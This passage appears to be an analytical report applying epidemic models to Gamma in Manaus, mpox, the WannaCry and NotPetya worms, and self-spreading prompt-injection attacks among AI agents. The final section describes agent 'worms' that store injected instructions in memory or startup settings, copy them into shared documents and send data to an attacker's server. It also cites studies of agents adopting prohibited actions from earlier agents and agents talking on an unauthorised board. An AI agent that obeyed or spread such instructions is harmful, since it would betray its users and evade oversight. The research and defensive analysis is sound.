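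Repeat blood donors provide a partial check. In *Reinfection by the SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant in blood donors in Manaus, Brazil*, Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022) looked for antibody levels that fell and then rose again. They found a clear rise of this kind in 13.6% of the people who apparently caught Gamma, or 39.3% including less certain cases. Most of the others were probably catching the virus for the first time. The original virus may have come close to running out of hosts in Manaus, but Gamma could infect some of the people who had become immune to the original virus. Gamma also spread more easily, so it could keep growing with a smaller share of the population susceptible.

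### Mpox

Mpox is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. A global outbreak began in May 2022 and reached more than 100 countries, mostly through sex between men. Cases fell steeply later that year. The number of sexual partners men have over a given period has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most men have few partners and a small number have very many.

Akira Endo and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2022 that a heavy-tailed distribution of sexual partners could explain why mpox spread so well in this group. It could also explain an early decline, once the men with the most partners were immune. Murayama, Pearson and colleagues developed this argument in *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (2023). *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* also finds that a heavy-tailed network can account for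 the epidemic's course there, and that mpox and HIV spread through similar networks.

Other researchers gave more weight to behaviour. Samuel Brand and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the British decline came from both lower transmission by each infected person and immunity among the men with the most new partners. Miguel Paredes and colleagues (2024) found that transmission in North America began to fall before vaccines had protected 10% of high-risk people in the United States. Vaccination therefore probably did not start the decline, but their finding does not distinguish the effect of behaviour from that of depletion.

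The most detailed attempt to separate them comes from Berlin, which recorded about 1,600 cases in 2022. In *Behavior change and infection induced immunity*, Gubela, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated the city's roughly 60,000 gay men, using survey data on their partners, vaccinations and changes in behaviour. They estimated that 12% caught mpox, about four times as many as doctors diagnosed. The share was 58% among men with at least two partners in three weeks and 8% among the rest. A man with mpox is infectious for only a few weeks, so he usually needs two partners within that time to pass it on, one who infects him and another whom he infects.

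In the simulation, R peaked at about 2.4 and fell to 1 around the end of June, when men were having half their usual contacts. If the reduction was spread evenly, it would have lowered R only to about 1.2, and immunity would account for the rest of the fall. Removing vaccination from the model made little difference to the decline. When the change in behaviour was removed instead, cases still fell over the summer, but only after 20% of the men had caught mpox, and the model fitted the recorded cases poorly.

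Gubela and colleagues also simulated mpox returning to Berlin after the outbreak. The average new outbreak infected 3.7% of the men if only vaccination had given immunity and 0.06% if only infection had, although far fewer men had been infected than vaccinated. Part of the difference comes from their assumption that infection protects more strongly than vaccination, but infection had also immunised the men who contributed most to transmission.

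The simulations are also relevant to Tkachenko's objection. When Gubela and colleagues completely reshuffled which men had many partners, a new outbreak infected an average of 1.3%, even with both kinds of immunity, which was more than without reshuffling but far below the original 12%. Replacing all the immune men with susceptible newcomers allowed an outbreak as large as the first. In this model, new arrivals restored the pool of susceptible men much more effectively than changes in behaviour among the men already there.

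### Telling depletion from behaviour

If depletion ended an epidemic, antibody surveys should find that a large share of the people who sustained it had been infected. A citywide average can miss this when transmission depends on a small group. Researchers have to survey people by their number of contacts, and it is hard to find enough people with the most contacts. In the Berlin antibody survey that Gubela and colleagues used to check their model, the three groups with the most partners had only 12 participants in total.

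The timing of a decline can also help show whether depletion caused it, but only if estimates of how many people had been infected are precise enough. In Manaus, R fell below 1 in late April 2020. Buss and colleagues estimated that between 5% and 46% of residents had caught the virus by then, a range so wide that depletion could have contributed very little or a great deal. The city had also introduced restrictions in March, and they concluded that restrictions and immunity had probably worked together.

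Measures of behaviour sometimes conflict. In a Dutch survey of 2,460 men during the mpox outbreak, half said they had reduced their number of partners. But *Factors potentially contributing to the decline of the mpox outbreak* found almost no change in patients' reported behaviour at sexual health clinics or in the share who tested positive for other sexually transmitted infections. The clinics asked about behaviour over the previous six months, which could hide a brief change. In Berlin, though, the share of positive tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea fell.

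The most informative test of whether an outbreak ran out of hosts is whether cases rebound when people resume their usual contacts. If the pool of susceptible people is depleted, cases should stay low. Influenza rebounded when pupils returned to the Chinese middle school. *Herd Immunity with Spatial Adaptation Based on Global Prevalence Information* (Panicker and Sasidevan, 2025) shows that such rebounds can repeat if many people become careful once infections pass a certain level and relax once infections fall below it.

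Britton and colleagues simulated lifting restrictions at the end of June 2020. After moderate restrictions, fewer than half the population had been infected and no second wave followed. Lifting severe restrictions led to a large second wave, and by its end more people had been infected than under moderate restrictions.

São Paulo shows how the test can mislead if researchers apply it too early. *Local protection bubbles* reports that new cases there fell from July 2020 even as people kept less distance, although surveys had found that at most 12% of residents were immune. Buss and colleagues estimated that 29% had been infected by October, which is hard to reconcile with the herd immunity threshold of about 12% that the earlier figures could suggest.

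The test is also harder to interpret if something else changes before contacts return to normal. In Manaus, the Gamma variant arrived. In Berlin, mpox stayed rare in the years after the outbreak, but about 18,000 men had received at least one vaccine dose by the end of 2022. Brand and colleagues predicted that without vaccination, a return to old habits would bring cases back in Britain.

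## 2017: WannaCry, NotPetya and the step from infections to damage

Code Red, Slammer and Witty each infected a large share of the machines they could reach. The two big worms of 2017 stopped far short of that. A researcher halted WannaCry within hours, and NotPetya targeted a single country. Even so, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, judge that these may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Their report for the research organisation GovAI is mainly about how AI might change the risk of such worms, but it also contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate the financial damage from infections.

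Both worms used EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had built to exploit a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March.

### WannaCry's off switch

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The worm scanned random internet addresses and other computers on the same network, and copied itself to any that had the flaw, without anyone having to open an attachment.

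Each copy of WannaCry first tried to connect to a web domain with a long, meaningless name. If the connection succeeded, the worm shut itself down; otherwise it encrypted the computer's files and spread. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, registered the domain that day, and the outbreak stopped. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written under the pseudonym MalwareTech, he explains that he did not at first understand the check. He came to think it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, since some of the test environments researchers use answer every web request.

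Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry infected 230,000 computers in about seven hours. The true figure could be several times higher. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, estimated that the worm had encrypted a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch took effect. Neino told the US Congress in June that the worm might have affected one to two million (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, 2017).

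All these numbers are small compared with the number of vulnerable computers. Microsoft said Windows 10 was not at risk, but about 400 million computers in active use ran Windows 8 or older. Fewer than that were vulnerable, because many owners had installed the patch in the previous two months. The 230,000 infected machines were 0.06% of the 400 million.

The kill switch did not reduce the number of vulnerable machines. They kept catching the worm, which then shut down without harming them, so their owners saw nothing wrong and had no reason to patch. Within a month Kryptos Logic had blocked more than 60 million infection attempts, which Neino thought could have hit at least 10 to 15 million different computers. Attackers flooded the company's servers with traffic to knock the domain offline. If they had succeeded in the first two days, the worm could have started spreading again. Mackenzie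 reported in *WannaCry Aftershock* that the worm still affected thousands of computers more than two years later.

### WannaCry in the laboratory

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, fitted several epidemic models to 15 runs of WannaCry in an isolated network of 51 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The runs differed in how many scans the worm made in parallel and how long it waited between them. Infected machines paused for irregular periods between attacks, so the researchers added a dormant compartment, D, to the SIR model:

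dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − μI − γ₁I + γ₂D

dD/dt = γ₁I − γ₂D

dR/dt = μI

Infected machines fall dormant at the rate γ₁ and become active again at the rate γ₂. Active machines leave the outbreak permanently at the rate μ (mu), which corresponds to γ in the SIR model.

In this model R0 is β/μ, which does not depend on the two dormancy rates. A dormant machine neither infects others nor recovers, so a pause delays the infections a machine causes without reducing their number. The final size equation is therefore the same as in the SIR model.

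The model fitted 14 of the 15 runs better than the other models did, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But each run infected only 5 to 10 machines. Runs with eight parallel scans infected 6.8 machines on average and runs with one scan infected 8.2, so faster scanning did not produce bigger outbreaks, although the numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some of the uninfected machines may have been immune, even though all of them ran a vulnerable version of Windows.

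Chernikova and colleagues' network had only 51 hosts, so their experiments cannot show how fast WannaCry spread across the internet. Halstead and Righetti nevertheless cite them as evidence that it grew exponentially, and they put its doubling time at about 1.2 hours. They give little weight to a different laboratory test, in which growth was not exponential, because its network had only 50 hosts, although that is nearly the same size as the network in the experiments they cite.

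The 1.2-hour doubling time also fits poorly with the infection count. A worm that doubles every 1.2 hours grows about 57-fold in seven hours, so it would have needed about 4,000 infected machines at the start to reach 230,000. Starting from one machine, it would have had to double about every 24 minutes. The 1.2-hour figure is best treated as an assumption for worked examples.

### A hundred times the pool, eight more hours

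Suppose that nobody had registered the domain and the worm had continued from 230,000 machines. On a logistic curve, the time until it has infected half the pool is:

time = doubling time × log₂(N/I₀ − 1)

N is the size of the pool, I₀ is the number of machines already infected, and log₂ gives the number of doublings. With a pool of 4 million, N/I₀ is 17.4, and log₂(16.4) is about 4.0 doublings, or 4.8 hours. With a pool of 400 million, N/I₀ is 1,739, giving 10.8 doublings, or 12.9 hours.

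| | Pool of 4 million | Pool of 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half infected, doubling every 1.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 12.9 hours |
| Half infected, doubling every 0.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 99% infected, doubling every 1.2 hours | 12.8 hours | 20.9 hours |
| 99% infected, doubling every 0.6 hours | 6.4 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Infected in the end | 4 million | 400 million |

When the pool is a hundred times as large, the worm takes about eight hours longer and infects a hundred times as many machines. Doubling the worm's speed halves all the times and leaves the last row unchanged.

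The table assumes the same doubling time in both pools. A purely random-scanning worm would double faster in the larger one, because K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If it doubled every 1.2 hours in a pool of 4 million, the same scanning rate would make it double every 43 seconds in a pool of 400 million, and it would go from 230,000 machines to half the pool in eight minutes. WannaCry was not purely random, because it also searched local networks. In addition, a probe from outside might not reach the many computers that shared a public internet address with others in their organisation.

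Halstead and Righetti's projection assumes steady doubling. It has the worm infecting 24 million machines after eight more hours and 444 million after thirteen, which is more than the total number of vulnerable machines. A logistic curve gives about 22 million and 205 million at the same times. They acknowledge the problem and expect that growth would have slowed markedly once the worm had infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines.

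In the real outbreak, the kill switch stopped the worm long before it ran out of machines to infect, so speed mattered a great deal. If the worm had started from the same 4,000 machines and doubled every 0.6 hours, it would have infected about 13 million before the switch, given a large enough pool, instead of 230,000. Kryptos Logic attributed the worm's danger to its speed. Thirteen hours would also have given many owners time to patch or unplug their computers. Attackers could get around this by keeping the worm harmless until it had spread widely, although Halstead and Righetti note that such a worm would be harder to write.

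### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Hackers from Russian military intelligence released it through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used for tax returns. It displayed a ransom demand but included no way to decrypt victims' files.

The patch for EternalBlue gave only partial protection against NotPetya, which also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others on the same network (Microsoft, *New ransomware, old techniques*, 2017). One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole company of patched ones. Whether a machine was susceptible depended on who had logged in where, as well as on whether the update had been installed.

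Two features kept NotPetya from spreading much further. It used EternalBlue only within networks, whereas WannaCry also used it to jump between them. It also restarted each computer 10 to 60 minutes after infecting it, which limited its time to spread. Microsoft concluded that the limited reach appeared deliberate, Security MEA reported. The earlier Witty worm involved a similar trade-off between destroying its hosts and using them to spread.

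NotPetya came close to saturating the networks it entered. Halstead and Righetti collect reports that it infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and virtually every Windows system in a group of hospitals. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup server in Ghana escaped because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. The worm used up many small pools of hosts and seldom crossed from one to another, so the total number of infections depended mostly on how many organisations it could enter.

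Nobody knows with any confidence how many machines NotPetya infected. Microsoft's monitoring found fewer than 20,000, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. That count looks far too low, since Maersk alone reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, though some of those may not have been infected. Halstead and Righetti use 664,000. Their figure rests largely on an anonymous security expert's estimate of 500,000 in Ukraine, which he based on what he had seen at several large enterprises. They add the rest of the world in proportion.

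### Losses at firms the worm never touched

The best evidence on NotPetya's cost comes from *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). The researchers searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles, and identified eight affected listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia for which they had customer and supplier data. Together, the firms reported losses of $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and Maersk $300 million, while the advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

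Crosignani and colleagues then compared changes in profits at 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these firms with changes at unlinked firms of similar size in the same country and industry. Relative to the comparison group, the customers' annual profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical firm's profitability. A conservative estimate of their combined loss is $7.3 billion, four times what the infected firms reported. Suppliers showed no significant loss, and neither did the customers' own customers.

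About 80% of the measured damage fell on firms that NotPetya did not hit directly. Slammer had also harmed people whose machines it never infected, by congesting networks, but NotPetya did so by halting ports and leaving orders unfilled. The losses depended on whether customers could buy elsewhere. Profits fell at customers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry, but not at those with five or more.

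The comparison may overstate the loss to the economy. If a Maersk customer lost business to a rival that used another shipping line, the rival's gain widens the gap between the two firms but does not add to society's loss. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. The skincare company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out governments, hospitals, unlisted companies and every firm in Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred.

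### The price of an infection

Halstead and Righetti add the two losses to get $9.1 billion, or $11.3 billion in 2023 dollars. A rough allowance for Ukraine raises this to about $17 billion. They also made an estimate from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. This works out at $1,100 per infection in Ukraine, and scaling it up for richer countries gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti settled on a total of the order of $10 billion, or about $17,000 per infection.

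That average is also flawed because it divides losses from outside Ukraine by infections that were mostly inside it. Dividing the $11.3 billion by the roughly 166,000 infections that their figures imply for the rest of the world would give about $68,000 per infection. Costs also vary greatly between firms. Maersk lost about $6,000 for every machine it reinstalled, excluding its customers' losses.

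No comparable study exists for WannaCry. Multiplying its 230,000 infections by $17,000 gives $4 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. Their lower estimate, about $1 billion worldwide, is based on a study that put the cost to English hospitals at £6 million. They have little confidence in this estimate. The British government put the health service's costs at £92 million, and they calculate that scaling up the £6 million and £92 million figures in simple proportion could give anything from $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

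### Worst cases

Halstead and Righetti also asked how much harm the two worms could have done in 2017 without the features that held them back.

| Method | Main assumption | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling | No kill switch and no patches, for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Apply Ukraine's claimed loss to the world | NotPetya costs 0.5% of world GDP | $408 billion |
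| Replace destroyed computers | NotPetya destroys 5% of 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | A worm that spreads by email encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third row contains an error, since 5% of 2 billion computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion. The row also leaves out lost business. The first row assumes that every infection costs as much as the early ones did.

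Halstead and Righetti call the first three methods naive, and their final judgement of around $100 billion relies on the Lloyd's scenarios. Those scenarios reach that total with far fewer infections than the 400 million in the WannaCry pool and a much lower cost per infection, about $2,600 to $2,800. Lloyd's assumed that a worm could infect little more than 40% of a company's computers and that the typical victim would lose about 15%, which is mild compared with what NotPetya did to some of its victims. A worm that doesn't need email could also spread more widely.

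The suggested range for damage from a worm released today is $10 billion to $150 billion. Better defences make widespread infection harder, because modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts scanning its network, even if the attack exploits an unknown flaw.

### Ten times the infections without ten times the damage

Halstead and Righetti give two reasons why damage might rise more slowly than infections. A company may have to stop work once a tenth of its computers are down, so losing the other nine tenths adds much less damage. Cleanup also gets cheaper per machine, because people can reuse the methods they worked out on the first million computers when they clean up a hundred million.

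Suppose a firm has 1,000 computers and shuts down when 100 of them are infected. The shutdown costs $10 million, and each infected computer costs another $500 to restore. The firm loses $10.05 million with 100 infections and $10.5 million with 1,000. Ten times as many infections raise the damage by less than 5%, while the average cost per infection falls from $100,500 to $10,500. Using the average cost per infection from a small outbreak to estimate the cost of a large one can therefore give a figure that is far too high.

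The shutdown probably matters more than the savings on cleanup. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, cleanup accounts for $8 billion of the $85 billion in losses, and almost all the rest is lost output and sales. Those losses depend on how many firms have to stop, so a worm that infects a few machines in each of many firms could do more harm than one that infects every machine in a few firms.

Halstead and Righetti guess that these effects make damage above $100 billion less plausible. But Crosignani and colleagues' results suggest an effect in the opposite direction. Customers with many alternative suppliers escaped NotPetya's effects because those suppliers were still working. In an outbreak large enough to stop most shipping lines at once, those customers would have no working alternative, and no rival would take over the lost business. Damage could then rise faster than infections for a while.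 Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

### From a limit on hosts to a limit on damage

However fast WannaCry spread, it could have infected only about 400 million susceptible computers. The corresponding limit on damage depends on the cost per infection, and the available estimates differ widely. At $17,000 each, 400 million infections would cost $6.8 trillion, compared with about $1 trillion at $2,600 each. Even the lower total is ten times Halstead and Righetti's worst case.

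A worm that infects more computers does not necessarily do more harm. If Neino's count of one to two million is right, WannaCry infected more computers than NotPetya but cost less than half as much. NotPetya destroyed more on each machine, and it stopped firms that hundreds of others depended on. An upper limit on total damage would have to include the most an infection can cost the host's owner and the most it can cost everyone else. For NotPetya's eight listed victims, the cost to everyone else was four times the cost to the victims themselves.

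## 2024 to 2026: malicious prompts that spread between AI agents

An AI agent can be the host in an outbreak even if nobody breaks into the computer it runs on. Most agents rely on a large language model, which receives its user's request and the text of an email, web page or file as one stream of words and can't reliably tell the two apart. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in such text, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. If the instructions also make the agent copy them into what it writes, other agents may read the copies and do the same.

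Researchers first demonstrated malicious prompts spreading between AI agents in 2024. An attack called Morris II copied itself through AI email assistants, and another called Prompt Infection passed directly between agents working in a team. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), both had to be built by hand for particular applications, and neither persisted from one session to the next.

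Whether an agent is susceptible depends on its model, the software around the model and what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that reads only its user's messages isn't exposed to the malicious prompt, and one without a memory loses the prompt when the session ends. An infected agent can't spread the prompt if no other agent reads what it writes.

### Infection through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulated groups of people who each had an AI assistant with its own memory and files. The assistants couldn't message one another and acted only when their users asked them to read, write or edit a document. An assistant that read a malicious document might store the document's instructions in its memory and later add them to an unrelated report, which a colleague's assistant would then read.

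The researchers built 36 small groups of 3 to 12 people, half set in workplaces and half in private life, and ran each group twice with each of four models. They also ran three groups of 30 people once with each model. Each small group started with one malicious document and each large group with three.

| Model | Readers of an infected document who catch the infection | Infected in small groups | Infected in large groups | R, agents infected by step 15 | R, agents infected in steps 16 to 30 |
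|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

An assistant counts as infected here if its memory kept the attacker's goal. Some goals were harmless, such as preferring a soft drink, while others involved repeatedly running software the attacker chose. In a separate test with only security-critical goals, the infected share in small groups fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

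### Did the outbreaks run out of agents?

In the large groups, R started above 1 and fell below it for every model, which the researchers attribute to the shrinking number of uninfected agents. A rough calculation supports this for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. About 40% of their agents were infected by step 20, and roughly one more caught the infection every two steps. Agents typically infected others about ten steps after catching it. By the time those infected in steps 16 to 30 infected others, around 40% of the agents were still uninfected. Multiplying an early R of 1.6 by 0.4 gives about 0.6, close to the later values in the table.

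No agent seems to have recovered, since their memories kept the instructions with no measurable loss over 15 steps. These outbreaks therefore resemble the SI model, in which growth ends as uninfected hosts run out. Of the 360 agents in the large groups, 42 never became infected, including 25 that had read no document known to be infected. The other 17 had read at least one without becoming infected, and 15 of them used GPT-5.6 Luna.

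The values of R are imprecise because each early figure comes from only 19 to 30 infected agents across three runs. One Kimi-K2.6 agent infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1. The later values are too low because some agents had little time left to infect anyone. The researchers also designed the large groups so that several documents could carry the infection to every agent and an outbreak would not die out trivially. The early R is therefore weak evidence of how easily such an attack would spread in a real office.

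Infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, because assistants had to wait for their users to exchange documents. In the small groups, only 18 to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants opened were infected, depending on the model.

The main attack also needs outside network access. Infected assistants send the documents they write to the attacker's server, which reinserts a clean copy of the instructions. A company could stop this version by blocking connections to unknown servers. The researchers tested a version without a server on one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It infected 21% of assistants well enough for them to spread it further, compared with 32 to 73% for the main attack. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the researchers spent little effort improving the version without a server.

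### Documents that stay infectious

An infected document can keep infecting readers long after its author has finished with it. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single document infected 14 agents directly over 41 steps. Those infections and the ones that followed from them made up 22 of the run's 30. In another run, the first assistant to read a malicious document resisted it, but three others read it later and were infected. Those three and the agents infected through them accounted for 25 of the 28 infections.

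Spread was uneven, as with mpox in people. The most prolific fifth of infected agents caused 69% of the infections, and each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose documents others read most in its run.

Because the documents stay in circulation, wiping an assistant's memory may protect it only until it reads another infected one. The researchers did not simulate such resets, so they could not measure how often assistants would be reinfected.

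### Agents that can catch it again

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes resets in its forecast. In March, the researchers had tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program also used in the shared-document study. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active installations. The attack gets into settings that the program loads every time it starts. A reboot removed Code Red, but this infection was still present after five restarts in all 90 trials where they checked.

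Someone has to restore the settings to remove the infection, and the agent is then as susceptible as before unless its owner also changes how it runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an SIS model with three inputs:

- k is the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts in each cycle of interaction.
- p is the chance that a contact passes on the infection.
- c is the share of infected agents that people clean in each cycle.

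The model turns these into a steady infection rate β, a steady cleaning rate γ and a lasting infected share:

β = ln(1 + k × p)

γ = −ln(1 − c)

infected share = 1 − γ/β

Early in an outbreak, each infected agent becomes 1 + k × p infected agents after one cycle. Growth at a steady rate β multiplies the number by exp(β) in the same time, so β is the natural logarithm of 1 + k × p. The second line converts cleaning in the same way. The third line follows from the SIS equation, di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi, because the infected share i stops changing when new infections balance cleaning.

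In 2,250 trials across five models, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 84% against MiniMax-M2.5, the least. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts and 5% cleaning per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, k × p is 5 × 0.40 = 2, so β is ln(3), or 1.099. The cleaning rate makes γ −ln(0.95), or 0.051. The infected share is therefore 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%.

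With 40,000 agents, about 38,000 would be infected at any time. People would clean about 1,900 of them in each cycle, and about as many would become reinfected. The number of agents limits how many can be infected at once, but not the total number of infections. After about 21 cycles at this level, the number of reinfections would equal the number of agents.

| Share of infected agents cleaned per cycle | Lasting infected share, Kimi-K2.5 | Lasting infected share, MiniMax-M2.5 |
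|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 37% | 58% |
| 70% | 0% | 27% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the first two rows and concluded that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a widespread outbreak. But the same formula, used for the last two rows, shows that cleaning ends the outbreak if it removes more than 67% of infections per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. The model measures time in cycles, not hours or days, so it is hard to judge whether people could clean that fast.

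### Infections per cycle are not R0

Zhang and colleagues also label k × p as "R0", which gives values from 2.0 to 4.2. But R0 counts all the infections a host causes while infected, and at 5% cleaning an infection lasts about 20 cycles. In their SIS model, R0 is β/γ, which is about 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for MiniMax-M2.5. They report this range too, and describe β/γ as the quantity that must exceed 1 for the infection to persist.

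Infections per cycle measure speed, and mistaking them for R0 can make a dangerous outbreak look harmless. If each agent contacts one other agent per cycle and the attack succeeds 63% of the time, the average across the five models, an infected agent causes 0.63 infections per cycle. An R0 of 0.63 would mean a shrinking outbreak, but at 5% cleaning the formula gives a lasting infected share of about 90%.

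Depletion still slows growth in this model. For Kimi-K2.5, growth stops once only about 5% of agents are susceptible. Cleaned agents then return to the susceptible pool and keep it at that level.

### How realistic is a lasting infection?

The forecast assumes that all 40,000 agents run the same model and mix at random. Zhang and colleagues tested chains of at most five steps. Agents weakened the instructions when they passed them on in their own words, and 74% of those handovers succeeded, compared with 96% when agents recommended a malicious add-on. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower, partly because people may notice the strange messages.

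The model also leaves out immunity, which owners of OpenClaw agents could provide. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that discards an agent's changes to its own settings, and the sandbox stopped the attack in every test. Owners who clean an agent and turn on the sandbox move that agent into the removed compartment of an SIR model, much as patching did for computers during the Code Red outbreak. None of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub used the sandbox, although only a minority of the files came from active installations.

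Blocking agents from running commands stopped the harmful actions but not the spread. About 70% of agents still passed the instructions on, compared with 76% without the block. With the block in place, counting infected agents would therefore overstate the immediate harm.

In an unrelated experiment, reported in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated 24 agents leaving a building and used a language model to update each agent's emotional state. Over 20 runs, the average share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds and then settled at 22%. The SIS model fitted this curve with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for the SIR model.

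This only weakly supports AgentWorm's forecast, because Durupinar measured alarm rather than attacks, and nothing in the simulation made agents immune to alarm. Neither model matched both the peak and the later plateau. With fixed rates, an SIS outbreak that starts small rises to its plateau without overshooting, so something else must have caused the fall from 47% to 22%. By then the agents had reached a safe area outside, which probably calmed many of them.

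### Outbreaks without an attacker

Harmful behaviour might also spread without anyone designing it to. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) proposed an epidemic explanation in which one agent goes wrong by accident, others copy it, and some later correct themselves. They wrote the paper partly in response to reports that OpenAI's agents had exchanged information on an unauthorised message board with about 1,200 participants.

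Their model tracks sessions, which are single runs of an agent. A session can be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and resetting it can make it susceptible again. R0 is the number of other sessions that receive an infected session's work before it stops, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the harmful behaviour.

The model separates how often outbreaks start from how far they spread. If an agent goes wrong on its own in one task out of 100,000, a million tasks would produce about ten such failures. Making these failures rarer would lead to fewer outbreaks, but it wouldn't change R0.

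Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents adopt harmful behaviour by giving four models a partly finished task in which an earlier agent was about to do something prohibited. The models took the prohibited action in 40 to 95% of the 20 scenarios. They did something harmful in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, and in 10 to 90% when someone directly asked for the same harmful action.

A separate test showed that two supposedly isolated agent environments could exchange data over a shared network. But Wu and colleagues did not observe an outbreak or estimate R0. They tested a single handover, using harmful histories written by a different model that had been modified to refuse less. They also ran only 20 ordinary tasks per model, too few to measure how often agents go wrong by accident.

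### One operating system, one model

Every group in the shared-document study used a single model. Concern about uniform software goes back at least to 2003, when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* about the dominance of Microsoft, whose Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. They argued that spare computers are no protection if one attack can reach them all. Using several kinds of computer limits the damage, just as a farmer who grows several crops won't lose them all to one blight.

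The worms of that period support only part of the argument. Code Red, Slammer and Witty all attacked software that ran on Windows, but each needed a flaw in one product, so none came near infecting every Windows computer.

In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add diversity to Windows Vista by scrambling code, to make it more resistant to worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, conceded that uniformity also helps defenders, who can manage risk consistently when every machine is alike. For example, turning on OpenClaw's sandbox by default could protect a large part of the pool at once.

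AgentWorm's formula gives a rough estimate of how much software diversity would reduce infections. If half of the 40,000 agents ran software that the attack couldn't infect, an infected Kimi-K2.5 agent would contact 2.5 susceptible agents per cycle instead of 5, and the infected share of the susceptible half would settle at about 93%. About 18,500 agents would be infected instead of 38,000. Almost all of the reduction comes from having fewer susceptible agents, because R0 is still far above 1.

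### How much models differ

That calculation assumes an attack works on half of the agents and fails completely on the other half. In practice, language models differ mainly in how often they follow an injected instruction.

In the largest comparison, 464 competitors tried to trick 13 models from 2025 into harmful actions without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the 0.5% rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts, if each attempt were independent. These attacks targeted single agents and did not copy themselves.

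Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. For the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, success rates on the other models ranged from 44 to 81%. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked on nine models. A mix of models may therefore stop a crude attack but not one that works on the most resistant model.

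Weaknesses also overlap between models from different companies. *CounterSteer* (2026) took attacks written for other models and tested them on gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 8 attacks would be expected to work on both, but 62 did.

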